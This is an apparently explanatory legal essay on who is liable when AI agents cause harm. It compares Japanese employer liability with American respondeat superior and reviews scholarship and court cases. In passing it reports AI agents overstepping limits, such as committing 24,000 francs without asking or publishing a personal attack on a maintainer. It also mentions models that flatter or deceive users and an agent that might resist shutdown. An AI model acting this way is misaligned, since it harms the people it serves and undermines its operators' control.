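Hypothetical case 7 is harder. A company sells online courses and has automated most of its customer support with an AI agent. A customer asks whether a course qualifies for a public tuition subsidy. The company's internal records show that it does not, but the agent finds information on the internet that the subsidy is widely available. The agent tells the customer that the course qualifies and encourages them to buy it. The customer enrols and then discovers the mistake.

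One possible claim requires a negligent employee. If the agent is not accurate enough to work alone, the company should use it only to support its staff. An employee who relied on the agent's wrong answer when advising the customer may have been negligent, because a subsidy can decide whether someone buys a course. If so, the company would be liable under Article 715. This claim fails if the agent answered the customer directly and no employee was careless.

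The customer could instead claim that the company itself was negligent. Faster answers, including at night and on holidays, could justify relying on the agent, but the company would still need a process at least as accurate as a reasonable support worker. METI would ask whether the company designed the agent to answer subsidy questions correctly, or to send them to a person if the agent could not answer them reliably. It might also matter whether the company corrected earlier errors and warned customers that an AI was answering. If the company did all it reasonably could, this claim would probably fail too.

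If a court applied Article 715 by analogy, it would look at the answer itself. A careful support worker would have checked the company's records and said that the course did not qualify. The agent gave its answer as part of the company's business, and the customer had no reason to doubt it. If courts treated the diligence defence as they do for human employees, the company would therefore have to pay even if it had built and run the system with care.

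### Who recovers only by analogy

If no employee was careless and the company's process was sound, the customer in case 7 could recover in tort only by analogy to Article 715. The customer may have other remedies under their contract with the company. The hotel's caterer has no such contract, so if the hotel's process was sound and its agent cancelled a booking that a careful clerk would have left alone, the caterer could recover from the hotel only by the same analogy.

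Suppose a company's human staff answer 10,000 subsidy questions a year and get 100 wrong, 60 of them through carelessness. An AI agent then takes over and gets 50 wrong, including 40 that a careful employee would have got right. Assume every wrong answer causes a loss and the company built and ran the agent's process with care.

| Who answers, and under which rule | Wrong answers | Customers who recover in tort |
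|---|---|---|
| Human staff, Article 715 | 100 | 60 |
| Agent, METI's approach | 50 | 0 |
| Agent, Article 715 by analogy | 50 | 40 |

The agent halves the number of wrong answers, so METI has good reason not to discourage its use. But under METI's approach, the customers it misleads bear the whole cost of its mistakes. Under the analogy, the company would compensate 40 customers instead of 60 and would still benefit from using the more accurate system.

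The analogy could also help a victim when the operator was negligent. METI considers an inspection firm that used an AI with 70 per cent accuracy when it should have used one with 90 per cent. The AI misses an object that a reasonable person would have found. Of 100 such objects, the weaker system misses 30 and the better one would have missed 10. If the better system finds everything the weaker one does, it would have found 20 of the 30 missed objects. The chance that it would have prevented a given victim's injury is therefore only two in three.

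That may not be enough, because Japanese courts require a high degree of probability. In the litigation over Minamata disease, a form of mercury poisoning, some courts reduced damages in proportion to the probability of causation, but METI expects this approach to have limited use for AI. Under the analogy, it would be enough that a reasonable inspector would have found the object, and the victim would not need to compare the two systems.

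### Whether METI considered the analogy

Neither the guidance nor the minutes of the four meetings discuss applying Article 715 to an AI system by analogy. The minutes are summaries, so a member may have raised the idea without METI recording it. METI meant to explain existing law, not to create new rules. That alone does not rule out the analogy, since METI extended the cash-machine rulings from banking to tort.

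At the fourth meeting, a member discussing case 7 came close to the same result for a different reason. The member thought the operator might be held liable for the AI's wrong answer, however careful the operator had been. METI did not adopt this view in the final guidance. It concludes that reasonable precautions make a finding of negligence less likely in case 7, even if the agent's answer is wrong.

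## How does respondeat superior compare?

Common-law countries have a form of employer liability called respondeat superior (Latin for "let the master answer"). The employer is liable for torts its employees commit within the scope of their employment, even if it took every care. For human employees, the results are close to those of Article 715. For AI agents, American lawyers face the same difficulty as Japanese ones, because respondeat superior also requires a tort by the employee.

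### The American rule

The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) is a standard source for the rule. The institute is a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. Courts often follow its Restatements but do not have to.

Under section 7.07, an employee is an agent whose principal (the person the agent acts for) controls, or has the right to control, how the agent does the work. Someone who promises a result and chooses their own methods is usually an independent contractor. As in Japan, the customer is not normally liable for an independent contractor's torts.

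Under respondeat superior, a company is not liable for someone's conduct merely because it profits from it; the company must also have a right to control that conduct. DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* (2006) describes a company that paid $8,000 to sponsor a website. The site's operator published an email accusing a woman of possessing looted paintings, and she sued. The sponsor was not liable for the operator's conduct because it had no right to control what he published.

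An employee acts within the scope of employment when doing assigned work or acting under the employer's control. An independent course of conduct falls outside that scope if the employee does not intend it to serve the employer in any way. Lawyers call a small departure from the job a detour and a complete one a frolic. Under respondeat superior, the Japanese car salesman who borrowed a company car after a film and killed a cyclist would probably have been on a frolic, so his employer would have owed nothing.

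Some courts look at the risks of the business instead of the employee's purpose. Huberman (2021), in *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*, discusses a 1968 American case in which a drunk Coast Guard sailor turned some wheels on a drydock wall for no apparent reason. The ship fell against the drydock and damaged it. The government had to pay because sailors regularly crossed the drydock drunk and such damage was a risk of running the ship. This reasoning resembles the close-connection test that Japanese courts use for assaults.

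The employer's own care is no defence because liability does not require the employer to be at fault. The court in the drydock case reasoned that a business should answer for accidents characteristic of its activities, and careful businesses have such accidents too. An employer can also be liable for its own negligence in hiring or supervising, which Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, distinguish from vicarious liability.

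| | Article 715 | Respondeat superior |
|---|---|---|
| Diligence defence in the text | Yes, for care in choosing and supervising | None |
| Diligence defence in practice | Courts almost never accept it | None |
| Test for the course of business | Outward appearance, or a close connection with the work | Assigned work or conduct under the employer's control; some courts look at the risks of the business |
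| Tort by the employee | Required | Required |
| Reimbursement | A fair share only; an employee who pays can also claim from the employer | Employer can in principle claim the full amount from the employee, but seldom does |

### Which differences would matter for an AI agent?

The diligence defence is the largest formal difference, but it would matter for AI agents only if Japanese courts revived it for them. The difference in reimbursement disappears because an AI agent has no money to reimburse its operator.

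The tests for the course of business could lead to different results. Section 7.07 depends partly on what the employee intended, and software has no personal business to pursue. A court might conclude that everything an AI agent does serves its operator, or that the test makes no sense for software. The Japanese tests avoid this problem because they depend on how the act looks or how closely it relates to the work.

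The American doctrine of apparent authority also protects outsiders who rely on appearances. The outsider must reasonably believe that the agent has authority, and that belief must be traceable to something the principal did. DeMott describes a man who bought old railcars using an email address at another company's domain. His cheque for about $115,000 bounced, and the seller sued the company that had given him the address. The seller lost, because otherwise even a night watchman with a company email address could sign the company's largest contracts. By the same reasoning, giving an AI agent a company email address would not be enough to make the company liable for the agent's promises.

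### Programs as instruments

In American law, an agency relationship requires both sides to consent, and both must be persons. According to Powell's *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* (2020), a comment on section 1.04 of the Restatement states that a computer program cannot be a principal or an agent and that programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". DeMott, the Restatement's Reporter, or chief drafter, compares programs to typewriters, calculators and fax machines.

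This works well for contracts, because an order sent through a machine is still the user's order. But a person whose tool harms someone is usually liable only for using it carelessly, unless a special rule imposes strict liability. If the hotel set up its purchasing agent carefully and the agent cancelled the caterer's booking, the caterer would have no claim under respondeat superior, because no employee committed a tort.

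The comment applies to programs "at present", which leaves room for change. Powell argues that the drafters had simple automated programs in mind, and that agency law should recognise as persons systems that can handle unexpected situations. If it does not, a system could still control a limited liability company with no human members. The company would be a legal person that could commit torts, although a state could prevent this by amending its company law.

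So far, the law has not taken this approach. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) finds that wherever the law has ruled on the status of AI systems, it treats them as objects, without rights or duties.

### Extending the rule without making AI a person

Anat Lior proposed an analogy with respondeat superior in a 2020 article, *AI Entities as AI Agents*. The person or firm behind the AI would take the employer's place. Lior favours strict liability for AI accidents and considers an agent a better comparison for AI than a product, an animal or a slave.

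Huberman reaches a similar result from corrective justice, the idea that tort law makes people repair the losses they wrongfully cause. Someone who carelessly injures a stranger while doing a job must pay, but may owe nothing if they reasonably give the job to a machine that injures the stranger in the same way. Huberman finds this incongruous because the machine acts for its deployer's purposes and the deployer chose to use something it could not fully control.

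Under Huberman's theory, autonomous machines would be "pure legal agents", which could make their deployers liable but would have no rights or duties themselves. Huberman writes about physical machines, such as self-driving cars, but most of the reasoning also applies to software.

Huberman would decide whether a machine had committed a tort by comparing its outward behaviour with a reasonable person's, as a court could under Article 715. This test does not require anyone to find the fault in the algorithm. If a self-driving car misses a stop sign and hits a pedestrian, the deployer is liable only if a reasonable driver would have seen the sign and avoided the collision.

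Huberman also discusses three crane accidents taken from the legal scholar Ryan Abbott. A human operator who misjudges the drop-off point and drops a steel frame on a passer-by may be negligent. If the crane tips over because of a defect, the claim is one of product liability. If a computer operates the crane and misjudges the drop-off point, Abbott would treat its mistake like the human operator's.

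One objection to applying respondeat superior to AI is that a machine cannot consent to be an agent or owe loyalty to anyone. Huberman replies that the law requires consent and loyalty because human agents have interests of their own, which machines lack. This assumes that machines reliably serve their deployers, but Gabison and Xian describe language models that flatter or deceive the people they are meant to serve. Still, loyalty mainly protects the principal, so it is hard to see why an injured stranger should lose a claim because the agent was disloyal to the firm that chose it.

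### Incentives and sanctions

Employers influence their staff through pay, promotion and the threat of dismissal. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) argues that these methods do not transfer easily to AI agents, which do not by default value money, freedom or reputation. Programming an agent to care about its own money would create the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to prevent. An agent that valued its freedom might resist being shut down. Kolt adds that AI agents often cause harm through incompetence, not disloyalty. For example, offering a bonus to a customer-service agent would not help it answer an unfamiliar question correctly.

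A lorry driver who fears for his job and savings has his own reasons to drive carefully, in addition to his employer's. If nothing can deter an AI agent, the ordinary rule loses this benefit, but there is more reason to make the operator pay. Respondeat superior puts pressure mainly on the employer, and an operator can replace an agent, restrict its access or require approval for risky steps. The operator usually cannot retrain the underlying model, however, so some of the cost has to reach the developer.

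Kolt does not propose applying agency law directly to software. One reason for caution is that if liability depended on control, operators could avoid it by leaving their agents alone, as they could under Article 715. Kolt would instead consider who could have prevented the harm and who can pay for it. Kolt also suggests adapting the Restatement's rule on negligent selection, training and supervision, but doubts that its limit to foreseeable harm suits systems as unpredictable as AI agents. Even without that limit, the rule would not help someone harmed by an agent whose operator had been careful.

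Under the Restatement, agents with special skills must meet a higher standard of care. Kolt warns that if the same rule applied to AI, large developers might avoid building specialised agents and leave that work to smaller firms whose products are less safe.

### Yao's alternative

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, would often place liability on the developer instead of the user. Yao sorts cases by how the person and the AI interacted:

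- If the person controls each step, the AI is a tool, and ordinary product liability applies.
- If the person sets a goal and the AI chooses the means, the AI resembles an independent contractor. The user is not automatically liable for means they neither controlled nor knowingly approved.
- If the AI gives advice that a person follows, the rules on professional negligence and misleading advice apply.
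- If the AI pursues a goal that nobody gave it, it is on a "computational frolic". The user is not liable, and the developer is strictly liable for a defective design.

To classify a harmful step, a court would examine the interaction log to see whether the step served the user's goal, whether it was within the agent's permissions, and whether the agent should have asked for confirmation. If the party controlling the log failed to keep it properly, the court could hold that against them.

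In one of Yao's examples, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. Yao classifies the agent as similar to an independent contractor because the sponsorship was a means to the man's goal. The developer or provider may be liable for letting the agent make such a commitment without asking him.

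The hotel's agent also chose a means to an authorised goal when it cancelled the caterer's booking to make room for tuna. Under Yao's approach, the hotel would not be liable just because the agent was working for it. Liability would depend largely on who set up the agent's access and left out a confirmation step. If the provider did so, the caterer would have to sue the provider.

The comparison between an AI agent and a contractor is weak. A contractor runs a separate business, and the people it harms can sue it. An AI agent uses the operator's accounts, earns nothing for itself and stops when the operator tells it to.

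The comparison with a frolic has a similar weakness. An employee on a frolic has left the employer's business to pursue private aims. DeMott rejects the comparison for malfunctioning programs, even when the user did not expect the malfunction. Huberman would hold the deployer liable because unwanted behaviour is a characteristic risk of using autonomous machines.

Yao has a good reason to focus on developers, who can build in spending limits and confirmation steps. But victims may find developers harder to sue. Gabison and Xian note that courts sometimes judge design defects much as they judge negligence, by considering what alternatives existed. Product liability also generally excludes purely financial loss, so it would not help a customer who bought a course because an agent gave a wrong answer about a subsidy.

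In February 2026, an AI agent published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its code. Its operator had told it to find bugs, propose fixes and blog, and reportedly did not review the post. Under respondeat superior, an employer would probably be liable if an employee hired to blog had defamed someone like this. Yao would instead base the operator's liability on how much freedom they knowingly gave the agent and whether they ignored warning signs.

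### German and European proposals

Section 831 of the German Civil Code makes a person who appoints a helper liable for damage the helper unlawfully causes while doing the job. The helper need not be at fault, so a court could apply the section to an AI agent by analogy without deciding whether software can be negligent. But its diligence defence, which resembles the one in Article 715, is more effective in practice. In 2019 an expert group advising the European Commission proposed that when autonomous technology does the job of a human helper, the operator's liability should match its liability for the human. The group would judge the technology by human standards until it outperformed people, and then against comparable technology, much as METI expects for Japan. National differences would remain, because a careful German operator could still use the diligence defence, which French employer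 liability does not include.

### What courts have decided

In *Mobley v. Workday*, the alleged agent is a company. Derek Mobley claims that Workday's software screened him out of more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disabilities. In July 2024 a federal court in California let him sue Workday as an agent of the employers that used the software, because they had allegedly given Workday the task of rejecting applicants. In May 2025 the court let him pursue the age claim on behalf of other applicants too. The case concerns discrimination statutes and the vendor's own liability, and it does not treat the software as anyone's employee.

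A Canadian tribunal came closer to that question in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including the chatbot. The tribunal disagreed, because the chatbot was part of the airline's website and the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. Since the airline was held liable for its own negligence, the ruling leaves open whether a company that had taken reasonable care would also be liable.

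In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her teenage son, who had talked at length with a chatbot. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida allowed product liability claims about the app's design to proceed, treating the app as a product.

Courts in other areas of law have had to decide whose act a machine carried out. The law blog Internet Cases compares a ruling involving the AI company Perplexity with two older copyright cases. It suggests that courts consider how specifically the person set the goal, whether the provider built the system to produce the unlawful result, and whether that result came from ordinary, foreseeable use. Similar questions could help divide liability between an operator and a provider.

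Under AB 316, a California statute approved in October 2025, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape liability just because the system acted autonomously. The victim must still show why the defendant is liable, for example by proving negligence or a defect.
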